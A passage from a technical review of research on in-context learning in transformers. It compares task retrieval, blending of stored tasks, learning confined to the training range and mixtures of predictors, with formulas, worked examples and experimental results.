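The outputs moved most of the way to the target. The figures without steering measure how far the network's normal output lies from a randomly chosen mixture, so they are not prediction errors.

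Two controls tested whether a network uses the hidden state only to pick the most likely task and then predicts as if that task were certain. Steering the Markov network to the corner of the most likely task gave a divergence of 0.092 from the target mixture, compared with 0.062 for the full blend. An ideal predictor that used only the most likely task matched the target near the corners of the triangle but did badly in the middle, where ignoring the other tasks discards the most information.

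The other control kept the same plane but assigned the tasks to the wrong corners. Swapping two task vectors raised the divergence to 0.143, and relabelling all three raised it to 0.198. The later layers therefore respond to particular positions in the triangle rather than to any change within the plane.

Yan and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions on the hidden states, two additional transformer blocks with suitable weights can turn an exact blend of this kind into the Bayesian prediction. The steering results show that training produced something close to such weights.

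This is detailed evidence about how a network carries out retrieval, and it agrees with Gibson and colleagues' finding that the pooled vector in their Markov network represents a posterior over seen chains. But three training tasks is far below the middle range. Blends of three dice also cover only a triangle in the five-dimensional space of possible dice, so they cannot express most new dice. With many more training tasks, Yan and colleagues' networks handle held-out tasks mainly through directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors, which fits the view that retrieval and general learning coexist.

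### A setting without task vectors

The geometric description assumes that once the context has identified the task, the hidden state depends only on the task and the current token. Yan and colleagues built a fourth setting to show that this assumption can fail. Each task is a balanced string of 20 brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. A training sequence consists mostly of random symbols, with the brackets of one string placed in order at random positions. To predict the next bracket, the network has to keep track of all the brackets so far.

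The number of brackets still open, a compact summary of the sequence, left between 58% and 84% of the variation in the hidden states unexplained, depending on the layer. The full sequence of brackets so far left only about 3% unexplained, so the network had kept the whole history. Where a bracket had to match a distant one, even the task and the last three brackets together left almost all of the variation unexplained. The averaging procedure can still produce a vector for each task here, but the vector no longer describes a state that the network approaches.

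Longer memory alone does not cause the failure. Yan and colleagues repeated their analysis on Markov chains whose next state depends on up to 10 previous states. The task and the right number of recent tokens again explained most of the variation, although the two effects did not simply add for chains of intermediate order with a two-symbol vocabulary. The bracket language differs because no fixed number of recent tokens is enough. Natural text also contains dependencies of no fixed length, so the convex view may not apply to every task a language model learns.

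### Storing each task as a region

For blending to help on held-out tasks, the prior must give some probability to tasks that are not on the list. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, analyse a prior that does this. It is a Gaussian mixture, in which each component is a normal distribution of task vectors around a centre $w^{(m)}$:

$$p(w)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m\,\mathcal N\!\left(w;\,w^{(m)},\,\tau^2 I\right).$$

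The component variance $\tau^2$ sets the size of each region, and $\pi_m$ is its share of the probability. To find the posterior, take one component at a time. Multiplying it by the likelihood of the examples gives, up to a constant, the log-density

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2-\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert w-w^{(m)}\rVert^2 .$$

This is the expression behind ridge regression, except that the penalty holds the estimate near $w^{(m)}$ instead of near zero. Setting the gradient to zero gives the new centre,

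$$\hat w_m=\left(X^\top X+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}I\right)^{-1}\left(X^\top y+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}w^{(m)}\right).$$

The component's new weight depends on how probable the examples were under the whole region. Averaging over the region adds its spread to the noise, so with $r_m=y-Xw^{(m)}$,

$$p_m\;\propto\;\pi_m\exp\left(-\tfrac12\,r_m^\top\left(\sigma^2I+\tau^2XX^\top\right)^{-1}r_m\right).$$

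The final estimate is $\sum_m p_m\hat w_m$. Examples therefore change the weights of the components and shift their centres. Lin and Lee identify task retrieval with the stage at which reweighting dominates, and the learning of new tasks with the stage at which shifting dominates. As $\tau$ goes to zero, the centres stop moving and the formula becomes the retrieval predictor. With a single component centred on zero and $\tau=1$, the formula is exactly the ridge regression used as the general predictor in the original testbed.

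Suppose each seen task in the two-task example has component variance 0.1, the noise variance is 0.25, and every example is again $x=1$, $y=0.4$. One example moves the centres from +1 to 0.83 and from −1 to −0.60. The weights become 0.91 and 0.09, so the estimate is $0.91\times0.83-0.09\times0.60=0.70$. After four examples, the centres are at 0.63 and −0.14, nearly all the weight is on the first, and the estimate is 0.63.

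| Examples so far | Retrieval (no spread) | Component variance 0.02 | Component variance 0.1 | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

With any spread, the estimate eventually moves towards the true value of 0.4. The upper centre's distance from this value after $n$ examples is $0.6/(1+n\tau^2/\sigma^2)$, so smaller regions need proportionally more examples to shift.

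In the retrieval predictor, each example multiplied the ratio of the weights by 24.5, without limit. Here, with a component variance of 0.1, the logarithm of the ratio after $n$ examples is $0.8/(0.1+0.25/n)$, which never exceeds 8. Once the task is known to be near 0.4, more examples add almost no information about which region it came from.

### Why error can rise before it falls

In the column for component variance 0.02, the error first grows, from 0.40 with no examples to 0.46 after one and 0.51 after two. It is still 0.45 after four and drops below its starting value only at seven examples. Reweighting quickly pulls the estimate towards the seen task at +1, which is further from the truth than the initial guess of 0. Shifting the centre then slowly corrects this. With a variance of 0.1, the centre moves fast enough that the error never exceeds its initial value.

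Lin and Lee prove a general version of this. Suppose the seen task that the context most favours would give a larger error than predicting with no examples, and the regions are small enough. Then, for some number of examples, the average error is higher than it is with no examples. They call this effect early ascent.

In their full model, each group of tasks also has its own typical inputs, so a new task's inputs can resemble those of the wrong group. In one of their test cases, one group has inputs around +1 and slopes around −1, and another has both signs reversed. The new task has inputs around +1, like the first group, and a slope of +1, like the second. When the training labels are noisy, the inputs initially outweigh the labels as evidence. In their calculation, weight moved towards the wrong group up to about 32 examples, and the error began to fall only after that.

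Language models sometimes show the same pattern. Lin and Lee cite GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The model's accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. They explain the drop by saying that a single example can lead the model to retrieve the wrong skill. Xie and colleagues had attributed it to the unfamiliar format of a prompt with examples, and the three accuracy figures fit either explanation.

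The theory describes an ideal predictor, so Lin and Lee also trained 10-layer transformers on data from such mixtures. The networks came close to the ideal predictions, though this became harder with more groups or dimensions. Transformers can therefore learn to blend regions when blending gives the best predictions.

But the training tasks for these networks really did form regions. Each training sequence came from a new vector drawn near one of the centres, so the supply of tasks was unlimited and the mixture predictor was the best solution to the training problem. In the experiments with a fixed list of tasks, the best solution treats each task as a single point, with no spread around it. If a network trained on such a list treats its tasks as regions, the spread must come from the network. Limited precision is an obvious candidate, since a network that cannot store thousands of vectors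 exactly might store each one approximately.

### Held-out tasks between seen ones

Raventós and colleagues tested their regression networks on tasks that lie between two seen ones. For a pair of seen vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$, they moved along the path

$$w_\alpha=\frac{\lVert w_i\rVert+\lVert w_j\rVert}{2}\cdot\frac{\alpha w_i+(1-\alpha)w_j}{\lVert\alpha w_i+(1-\alpha)w_j\rVert},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

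and averaged the error over many pairs. The rescaling is necessary because the plain average of two random vectors is shorter than either, and a short vector is an easier target. The middle of a path is a substantially new task. Two random vectors in 8 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so the midpoint is about 45 degrees from both.

A network that blends only under uncertainty should match the retrieval predictor along the whole path. With 32 training tasks, the network matched it, and its error in the middle of the path was well above that of ridge regression. With 1,024 tasks, the network did better there than the retrieval predictor but worse than ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks, it matched ridge regression even in the middle.

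Uncertainty alone cannot explain the result at 2^10 tasks, because the network's estimates on new tasks were better than averaging under the retrieval formula allows. The result fits the idea of stored regions, which predicts intermediate performance, but it would also fit any procedure partway to ridge regression, since ridge works equally well between seen tasks and elsewhere. A sharper test would compare the midpoints with held-out vectors that are just as far from every seen task but do not lie between two of them. If networks blend neighbouring solutions, they should do better on the midpoints.

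### The smoothed retrieval predictor

Raventós and colleagues also tested stored regions directly. They replaced each seen vector in the retrieval predictor's prior with a normal distribution around it, which gives Lin and Lee's formula with one component per training task and equal prior weights. They then searched for the component variance that gave the lowest error on held-out tasks. This choice of variance is the most favorable one for the hypothesis, because a network has no access to the held-out tasks during training.

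Smoothing improved the retrieval predictor on held-out tasks, but with 2^13 (8,192) or more training tasks, the transformer had a lower error than the smoothed predictor with the best possible variance. Raventós and colleagues conclude that the network uses something more sophisticated than a smoothed list of its training tasks.

Blurring seems to fall short because it cannot fill the gaps between the seen tasks without making the prior too wide. The seen vectors come from a normal distribution with variance 1 in each coordinate, so adding a spread of $\tau^2$ around each of them produces a prior with an average variance of $1+\tau^2$. A spread small enough to keep this variance close to 1 leaves gaps between the regions. The spread can shrink to zero without leaving gaps only if the number of seen tasks is unlimited.

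The effect of further training is also hard to reconcile with limited precision when there are many tasks. If the spread came from imprecise storage, training on more sequences from the same tasks should narrow it and bring the network closer to the retrieval predictor. That happened below roughly 2^14 tasks, but above that number further training brought the network closer to ridge regression.

Given these results, the stored-region account is weakest where networks generalize best. It remains possible in the lower part of the middle range, including at 2^10 tasks, because Raventós and colleagues report an advantage over optimal smoothing only from 2^13 tasks upwards. They also gave every task the same spread in every direction, so their comparison does not cover a network that stores common or isolated tasks more precisely than others, or one that merges several neighbouring tasks into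 one region.

But this freedom makes the hypothesis harder to test. A mixture with enough adjustable regions can approximate almost any prior, and if all the regions merge into one centred on zero, it becomes ridge regression. Blending is a distinct explanation only if it predicts that a network's estimates on held-out tasks still lean towards particular seen tasks, by an amount that depends on where those tasks lie.

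## The view that networks learn new tasks only within the range of their training tasks

In most of the experiments so far, the held-out tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the results cannot show whether a network's algorithm works outside that distribution. For instance, Garg and colleagues concluded that their network encodes an algorithm for linear functions "very different from those seen during training", but they based this on new functions drawn from the training distribution.

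A third account of what networks do between memorizing their training tasks and learning a general algorithm is confined learning. The network solves tasks it never saw, so it is not retrieving a stored solution, but it fails on tasks outside the region or family of functions that training covered. A region might be all regression vectors that point in roughly the same direction, and a family might be all linear functions.

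### Training on part of a sphere

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) restricted the region of training tasks directly. Their tasks are regression vectors of length 1 in 10 dimensions, so every task is a point on a sphere. They picked one point as the pole and trained only on vectors within an angle $\phi$ of it, which form a cap that covers the whole sphere when $\phi$ is 180°. They trained 12 transformers on sequences of up to 50 examples, one for each $\phi$ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. They then tested each transformer on narrow bands of vectors at increasing distances from the pole, almost up to the opposite point.

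With noiseless targets, networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new vectors inside the cap and much worse outside it. With caps of about 120° or wider, the error was low and nearly the same over the whole sphere, including the part left out of training. A network can therefore learn the general solution without training on the whole sphere.

This measure of diversity does not depend on the number of tasks. Each training sequence used a new vector, so every network trained on about 7.4 million tasks, and only the spread of those tasks differed. A network trained on millions of tasks inside a 15° cap could not handle tasks from the rest of the sphere.

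Dimension also affects the two measures differently. Raventós and colleagues needed more training tasks in higher dimensions, whereas the threshold of Goddard and colleagues stayed near 120° even when they reduced the problem to three dimensions. A 120° cap covers 75% of the surface of a sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, so the share covered cannot determine the threshold. Networks with two, three and ten layers also had the same threshold. It rose to about 135° when the targets were noisy or when the network had to classify inputs instead of predicting a number. For a small nonlinear function, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how the team sampled the parameters, and no theory yet predicts any of these angles.

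In a second experiment, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks, varying both the width of the cap and the number of fixed training vectors in it, from 4 to 2,048. The networks fell into three regimes.

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks near the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Too few for the width of the cap | Fails | Fails |
| Many, in a narrow cap | Succeeds | Fails |
| Many, in a wide cap | Succeeds | Succeeds |

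The second row is confined learning, and the first looks like task retrieval, although Goddard and colleagues call it "in-weights learning". On paths between two task vectors seen in training, networks with few training tasks performed about as well as the retrieval predictor, and networks with more tasks performed better. The wider the cap, the more tasks a network needed to leave the first regime. The exact boundaries depend on the error cut-off the team chose for success.

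Confinement helps when the context contains few examples. Networks trained on narrow caps then had a lower error inside the cap than ordinary least squares, because they had already learned roughly where the vector points. With long contexts, however, the network trained on a 15° cap did worse than least squares even on its own cap. Above the threshold, the networks performed much like least squares throughout.

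### Combinations of training tasks

Some tasks that look new are combinations of familiar ones. Kwon, Xu and colleagues work out this case exactly in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. They train on regression vectors from two low-dimensional subspaces, such as two lines through the origin, and test on vectors outside both.

Their mathematics covers linear attention, a single attention layer without the usual softmax function. In the simplified form they analyse, the layer computes an average over the examples and multiplies it by a learned matrix $A$:

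$$\hat w=A\,c,\qquad c=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_i .$$

With standard normal inputs, $c$ approaches the true vector $w$ as examples accumulate. For long contexts, the best $A$ leaves unchanged every vector in the span of the training tasks (the set of all their weighted sums). It removes any component perpendicular to the span, because during training that component of $c$ was only noise. The estimate is therefore the projection of $w$ onto the span.

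Suppose the training tasks in three dimensions all have the form $(a,0,0)$ or $(0,b,0)$. The new task $(3,4,0)$ has zero probability under this distribution, but the layer recovers it because it lies in the span of the training tasks. The task $(3,0,4)$ lies outside the span, so the estimate settles at $(3,0,0)$. This leaves a squared error of 16, which more examples do not reduce.

Kwon and colleagues prove both halves in general. Anywhere in the span, the error falls to the level of the noise. If the test subspace is tilted out of a $q$-dimensional span by an angle $\theta$, the error beyond the noise is

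$$q\sin^2\theta ,$$

even with an unlimited context. With $q=10$ and a tilt of 30°, this is 2.5, compared with 10 for always predicting zero. An earlier paper, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025), has a version of the first result for contexts of finite length. Six-layer transformers trained on two 5-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space behaved in the same way, both inside the span and outside it.

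Success on combinations can therefore look like wider generalization. A vector between two training subspaces is outside the training distribution by the usual definition, but the layer needs only directions that training supplied. Linear attention cannot handle such a vector differently from the training tasks, because its best matrix depends on those tasks only through their covariance, and two 5-dimensional families in equal shares have the same covariance, up to scale, as one 10-dimensional family. An ideal predictor for the actual training distribution would instead choose one subspace or the other and fail on the combination.

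Kwon and colleagues conclude that test tasks must lie in the span of the training tasks, and they present this as an explanation for earlier reports of generalization, including that of Goddard and colleagues. The span rule explains only part of those results. Vectors from any cap, even one of 15°, span all 10 dimensions, so the rule predicts success over the whole sphere at every cap width. Linear attention of this form is also exactly as accurate on $-w$ as on $w$, because reversing the sign of every target reverses its estimate, whereas transformers trained on narrow caps failed near the opposite pole. That failure must involve the nonlinear parts of a transformer, which the theory leaves out.

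### Alignment between training and test tasks

The span rule has a hard edge because it assumes unlimited context. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derive the error of linear attention when the context, the number of training tasks and the number of training sequences are all limited. Training vectors come from a normal distribution with covariance $C_{\text{train}}$ and test vectors from one with covariance $C_{\text{test}}$. In high dimensions, the error is the sum of two terms. One depends on the test tasks only through their average size, and the other measures misalignment:

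$$e_{\text{misalign}}=\frac1d\,\mathrm{tr}\left(C_{\text{test}}K\right),\qquad K=qF+(q\tilde\lambda-s^2)F'.$$

The matrix $F$ is close to $(R_k+sI)^{-1}$, where $R_k$ is the covariance of the $k$ vectors that training actually included, and $F'$ is its derivative with respect to $s$. Here $q$ is a training-error term, unrelated to the dimension $q$ above. The effective noise is

$$s=\frac{\rho+c_{\text{train}}}{\alpha}+\tilde\lambda,$$

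where $\rho$ is the noise variance, $c_{\text{train}}$ is the average training variance per direction and $\alpha$ is the number of examples in the context divided by the dimension. The term $\tilde\lambda$ is zero once there are more than $d^2$ training sequences.

$K$ assigns a weight to each direction in task space, and the misalignment error adds up the weights of the directions in which the test tasks vary. Directions with little variation in training get the largest weights. With unlimited training tasks and sequences, the weight of a direction with training variance $\lambda$ reduces to $(s/(\lambda+s))^2$, the share of the squared signal in that direction that the estimate misses. The table below gives this share for $c_{\text{train}}=1$ and $\rho=0.01$.

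| Training variance in the direction | Context twice the dimension | Context 40 times the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 4% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

With a short context, the layer nearly ignores directions that were rare in training. With a longer context, it recovers them, but not directions that were absent from training. As the context grows without limit, the table reduces to the span rule. How confined a network appears therefore depends on how many examples the experimenter provides.

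Adding training tasks can therefore raise the error. Letey and colleagues find that this can happen when the test tasks vary mainly in directions that were weak in training. Training on the test distribution itself is also not always best. With few training tasks, concentrating them in the strongest directions can lower the error on a broader test distribution, but too much concentration raises it again, and the advantage fades as the number of training tasks grows.

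The formula's misalignment term also tracks the error of a two-layer transformer with softmax attention, with a rank correlation of 0.99 across many choices of $C_{\text{test}}$. This is good evidence that alignment matters outside linear attention. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because a much simpler measure, which weights each test direction by the inverse of its training variance, reached 0.96.

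### Choosing a family and fitting it

Training can also confine a network to particular kinds of function. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on mixtures of function families. One mixture combined linear functions of 20 inputs with linear functions that use only 2 of the 20. The network had to work out which family a sequence came from and then estimate the coefficients. It did nearly as well on each family as a network trained on that family alone. This resembles task retrieval, except that the network selects a known family of functions and must still learn the particular function.

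They then trained a network on straight lines and sine waves and tested it on weighted sums of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when one component dominated but erratic when both contributed substantially. They broke down similarly at unusual frequencies. About 100 of the billion training sequences had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5, and the network could not fit waves well outside that range.

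In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained separate transformers on three families of functions (linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks) and tested each transformer on all three. For comparison, they fitted a model from the training family to the test examples by gradient descent. With enough examples, the transformer's error on an unfamiliar family came close to that of the fitted model. For example, a transformer trained on linear functions responds to quadratic data much as a linear fit does.

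The transformers' resemblance to least squares is more convincing because it goes beyond average error. When the data do not fit a linear model, the error of least squares spikes where the number of examples equals the number of dimensions. The transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions had the same spike at 20 examples, but only on unfamiliar families.

Wang and colleagues also trained one network on all three families and tested it on four others, including cubic functions. On each test family, its error was close to that of the best single-family network. They explain this with the reweighting of components in Lin and Lee's mixture model, where the network uses the training family closest to the test family, even though none is correct.

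In another experiment, the network handled unfamiliar labels more easily than unfamiliar rules. It had to compute a linear function and report the result using arbitrary label vectors that appeared in the context. Training with a wider range of labels let it use labels it had never seen. When the team replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, the network could no longer do this, and a wider range of labels did not help.

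Wang and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Raventós and colleagues, though Wang and colleagues present them as a refutation. They trained on up to a million linear vectors, far more than the original experiment needed, and saw no improvement on quadratic functions or neural networks. But the held-out tasks in the original experiment were still linear functions. With inputs symmetric about zero, these quadratic functions are uncorrelated with every linear one, so a perfect linear learner would do no better on them than predicting zero, however many linear tasks it trained on.

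Evidence conflicts on whether networks can learn combinations of the function families they trained on. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks. The first trained on multiples of five sine and cosine waves, each presented alone. The second trained on four of these waves and on one kind of sum, $\sin x$ with $\sin 2x$. After more than 30 examples, the first network's average squared error on combinations was 0.049 and the second's was 0.0015, compared with 0.156 for random guessing. The second network also succeeded on sums of all four waves, so it seems to have learned from a single pairing that waves can be added.

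Under the span rule, the first network should have succeeded too. Kwon and colleagues did see this kind of success with three cosine functions, where training on each function alone gave low error on all their combinations. Their sequences had 150 examples, while Zhang and colleagues report errors only up to 40 examples, but the first network was improving so slowly that context length may not explain the difference. Evidently, a network can fail to learn a nonlinear function even when that function is in the span of its training functions.

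The pattern extends beyond regression. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) studies a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. Training covered several mechanisms separately. On unseen pairs of mechanisms, accuracy rose from 31.6% with no context to 69.3% with 256 context examples. For an unseen rule, in which a gate blocks horizontal movement, context raised overall accuracy but lowered it in the cases where the gate should block movement. In those cases, the model often predicted motion through the gate.

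### A halfway strategy, or the general algorithm for a smaller world?

Researchers can accept all of these results and still disagree about what a confined learner is. On one reading, it has learned the general algorithm for a narrow range of tasks. Every predictor needs a prior to learn from limited data, and even ridge regression, the general predictor, fails on quadratic functions. If training covers only some tasks, the best predictor for those tasks is the general predictor for that narrower range. For example, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Representations*, prove that when every training function is a weighted sum of a fixed set of basis functions, a one-layer transformer learns ridge regression over that set. The transformer stores no list of tasks, so on this reading it is not partway between memorizing and learning a general algorithm.

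The argument against this view is that trained transformers do not behave like the ideal predictor for their training tasks. When those tasks are vectors in a cap of the sphere, the ideal predictor gives no weight to any vector outside the cap, so with a long context its estimate settles on the nearest vector inside. If the true vector lies an angle $\gamma$ beyond the edge, the squared error is $2-2\cos\gamma$. A network trained on a 90° cap and tested at 175° should therefore have an error of 1.83, which is worse than always predicting zero. In the experiments of Goddard and colleagues, networks trained on caps of 45° or more did better than this predictor near the opposite pole. Networks that always learned the ideal predictor would also fail outside their cap until it covered the whole sphere, but the trained networks stopped failing once the cap reached 120°.

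Changes of scale give another reason for doubt. If all the targets are ten times larger, ridge regression's estimate is also ten times larger. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) tested a 12-layer transformer on least-squares problems whose targets had a different distribution from those in training. Gradient descent, a standard numerical method for such problems, still works after this change, but the transformer became much less accurate. An alternative architecture, applied repeatedly to refine its answer, had 10,000 times less error on the shifted targets. Defenders of the first reading can reply that training rewards accuracy only on training tasks, so a network may match ridge regression on those tasks and give arbitrary outputs elsewhere. But a network that matches an algorithm only in familiar cases has not clearly learned it.

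One could separate the two readings by recovering the network's implied regression vector from its predictions on many queries, for tasks at increasing distances beyond a cap, and repeating this with longer contexts in both training and testing. If the network uses the ideal predictor for tasks confined to the cap, the vector should stop at the cap's edge, and the error for a task at an angle $\gamma$ past the edge should be $2-2\cos\gamma$ however many examples the network receives. With a 60° cap, the error would be 0.27 at 90° from the pole and 1.00 at 120°. An estimate that continued past the edge would count against this reading. If it also moved closer to the truth with more examples, the network would be acting as if it had a prior with soft edges, wider than its training range.

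The errors near the opposite pole already favour the second reading for caps between 45° and 120°, but the question is open for narrower caps. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) proposes a related experiment that does not use this geometry. It would vary a task's distance from the training mixture and check whether performance declines smoothly or breaks down abruptly. The experiment would also need to rule out near-copies of the test task in the training data, because a network could retrieve one and appear to have learned something new.

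## The view that retrieval and general learning coexist in one network

A network could also contain both a way to retrieve tasks seen in training and a way to learn new ones. On this view, the two together can produce behaviour between that of the retrieval predictor and the general predictor, without a separate intermediate strategy.

Retrieval and general learning could coexist in one network in several ways. The network might average the two predictions on every input, or it might retrieve on some inputs and infer on others. It might also memorize some of its training tasks and treat the rest as if they were new. An average over several training runs can also fall between the two predictions, even though each network uses only one strategy. People could call any of these a mixture, but each needs its own evidence.

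### Averaging the two predictions

Wurgaft and colleagues model a network's prediction $h$ as a weighted average of the retrieval predictor's output $M$ and the general predictor's output $G$:

$$h=\sigma(\eta)\,M+\bigl(1-\sigma(\eta)\bigr)\,G,\qquad \sigma(\eta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}} .$$

The number $\eta$ is the log odds in favour of retrieval. At $\eta=0$ the two predictors have equal weight, and at $\eta=2$ retrieval has 88% of it. The log odds depend on the number of training steps $N$ and the number of training tasks $D$:

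$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\log 2\,\bigl(K_M(D)^{\beta}-K_G(D)^{\beta}\bigr).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the retrieval predictor's advantage in loss on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the two predictors, which the team estimated by compressing the code and data each needs. The retrieval predictor fits the training data better but is more complex because it includes a list of the tasks. The formula is based on the assumption that networks are biased toward simple solutions until enough training data outweighs that bias.

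The fit has only three free parameters. The scale $\gamma$ and the exponent $\alpha$ determine how quickly evidence for the better-fitting predictor builds up during training, and $\beta$ determines how much complexity matters. When the team widened the network's feedforward blocks, the fitted $\beta$ fell, so complexity mattered less and retrieval had more weight.

They tested the formula on the urn task, on linear regression and on a classification task. In the classification task, the training set is a list of $D$ items, each a random vector with a fixed label of 0 or 1. A sequence contains noisy copies of some items with their labels, followed by another noisy copy of one of them without its label. The network can either recall the label from training or copy it from the context.

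In each setting, they fitted the three parameters to the network's predictions at some combinations of $N$ and $D$, then used them to predict its behaviour at others. They repeated this for 72 sets of conditions in all, varying the network's width, the context length and the dimension of the task. The mean $R^2$ was 0.97 in regression, the mean agreement with the network's answers was 0.92 in classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 in the urn task.

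The figure for regression is weaker evidence than it looks, because both predictors come close to the true vector on seen tasks once a sequence has many more examples than dimensions, so almost any weights would fit at late positions. A stronger result is that the formula's weights correlated at 0.98 or more, in all three settings, with a separate measure of how close the network was to each predictor. Three parameters therefore capture how the balance between the predictors shifts over many training runs. But the team fitted and tested the formula on sequences from seen tasks and left held-out tasks for future work.

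### Fixed weights and weights that follow the context

In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the weights depend on how the network was trained and stay the same for every input. A network that contained both strategies could do better by setting the weights according to the context. It should rely on the general predictor when no training task fits the examples.

The earlier one-dimensional example, with seen tasks at −1 and +1 and a held-out task at 0.4, shows the difference. Suppose two networks each start by giving both predictors a weight of one half. One network keeps these weights, while the other updates them by Bayes' rule, according to how probable the examples are under each predictor's prior.

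| Examples so far | Retrieval estimate | Ridge estimate | Average with fixed weights | Average with updated weights | Updated weight on ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | above 0.999 |

With fixed weights, the estimate settles at 0.70 instead of the true value, 0.4. If the weight on retrieval is $p$, the remaining squared error is $p^2$ times that of retrieval alone, so an equal average leaves a quarter of the squared error however long the context. The estimate approaches 0.4 if the weights are updated. On sequences from seen tasks, the same updating would shift the weight towards retrieval.

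Both networks average two predictions, but only the second detects when a task is new. The two predictors end up agreeing on seen tasks, so a close fit there cannot show which of the two a trained network resembles.

### Fitting four algorithms at once

Park and colleagues used a similar average for their Markov networks, with all four of their algorithms in it (retrieval and inference, each with single-state or pair statistics). For each network at each stage of training, they looked for the weights $w_a$ that minimize

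$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(p_{\text{network}}-\textstyle\sum_a w_a\,p_a\bigr)^2\Bigr],\qquad w_a\ge 0,\quad \sum_a w_a=1,$$

where $p_a$ is the prediction of algorithm $a$. They used only sequences from seen chains. Unlike Wurgaft and colleagues, they fitted new weights at every stage, which makes a good fit easier to obtain.

The fits were almost perfect in every setting. In a network trained on 64 chains, most of the weight moved from single-state inference to pair inference. After about 1,000 steps, the weight began to shift slowly towards pair retrieval. With 128 chains and a different way of encoding positions, single-state retrieval dominated for a long time before either pair algorithm gained much weight. The loss on seen chains changed smoothly, so these shifts would have been hard to notice from it alone.

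In the more convincing test, Park and colleagues used the weights they had fitted on chains the network had seen to predict its performance on new ones. The predictions reproduced both the sudden improvements and the later declines in performance. Since the fit used no data from new chains, the weights must capture something real about the network's behaviour.

An almost perfect fit is also evidence that the network does not often switch between the two algorithms from one seen chain to the next, at least where the algorithms give clearly different answers. If it used retrieval on a random half of its inputs and inference on the other half, the best fixed weights would be one half each, and the remaining error would be a quarter of the average squared difference between the two predictions.

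A single computation whose output falls between the two formulas' predictions could also produce this fit, so the fit does not show that the network computes two predictions and then averages them. Researchers have to look inside the network to find separate parts.

### Separate directions for common and new tasks

Yan and colleagues did this with a training set designed to encourage both strategies. Three common tasks made up 90% of the training data, and a large number ($2^m$) of rare tasks made up the rest. The team used the same three settings as in their work on blending: dice, Markov chains and linear regression.

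The three common tasks give three task vectors, which lie in a plane within the space of the network's hidden states. When there were few rare tasks, this plane accounted for much of the variation in the hidden states even on sequences from held-out tasks. This share fell as the number of rare tasks grew, and with many of them the hidden states for held-out tasks were nearly perpendicular to the plane. The share started high in all the networks, so the separation developed during training.

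In a space with 128 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given plane, so being nearly perpendicular is not remarkable in itself. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their result with random subspaces. The directions that held-out tasks depend on began inside the plane and moved out until they overlapped with it no more than random directions would.

There is a reason for general learning to leave the plane, since blends of three dice cannot express most new dice. Yan and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on how far from the plane some hidden states must lie:

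$$\text{distance}\;\ge\;\frac{c-\delta}{L}-\frac{C}{2^{d_0/k}-1}.$$

Here $d_0$ is the number of independent ways in which the correct predictions can vary, $k$ is the dimension of the task-vector subspace, and $\delta$ is the error the network may make. $L$ is the largest rate at which predictions can change as the hidden state moves, and $c$ and $C$ are constants. The proof counts how many distinguishable predictions fit into a limited region near the subspace. If $d_0$ is much larger than $k$, there are too many predictions to fit, and the second term almost vanishes. The bound shows only that the network must leave the subspace, not why it leaves in a nearly perpendicular direction.

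To test what each part does, the team changed the hidden states in the middle layers. In one intervention, they subtracted the component in the task-vector plane. In the other, they reversed the sign of the component in a small perpendicular subspace by subtracting more than the whole component. They had found this subspace by searching for directions that matter on held-out data from the rare tasks.

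They expressed the damage as a percentage of what the network gains from context. At 100%, the context no longer helps, and above 100% the network does worse than it would without learning from context.

| Setting | Task-vector plane: damage on common tasks | Task-vector plane: damage on new tasks | Perpendicular subspace: damage on common tasks | Perpendicular subspace: damage on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
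| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

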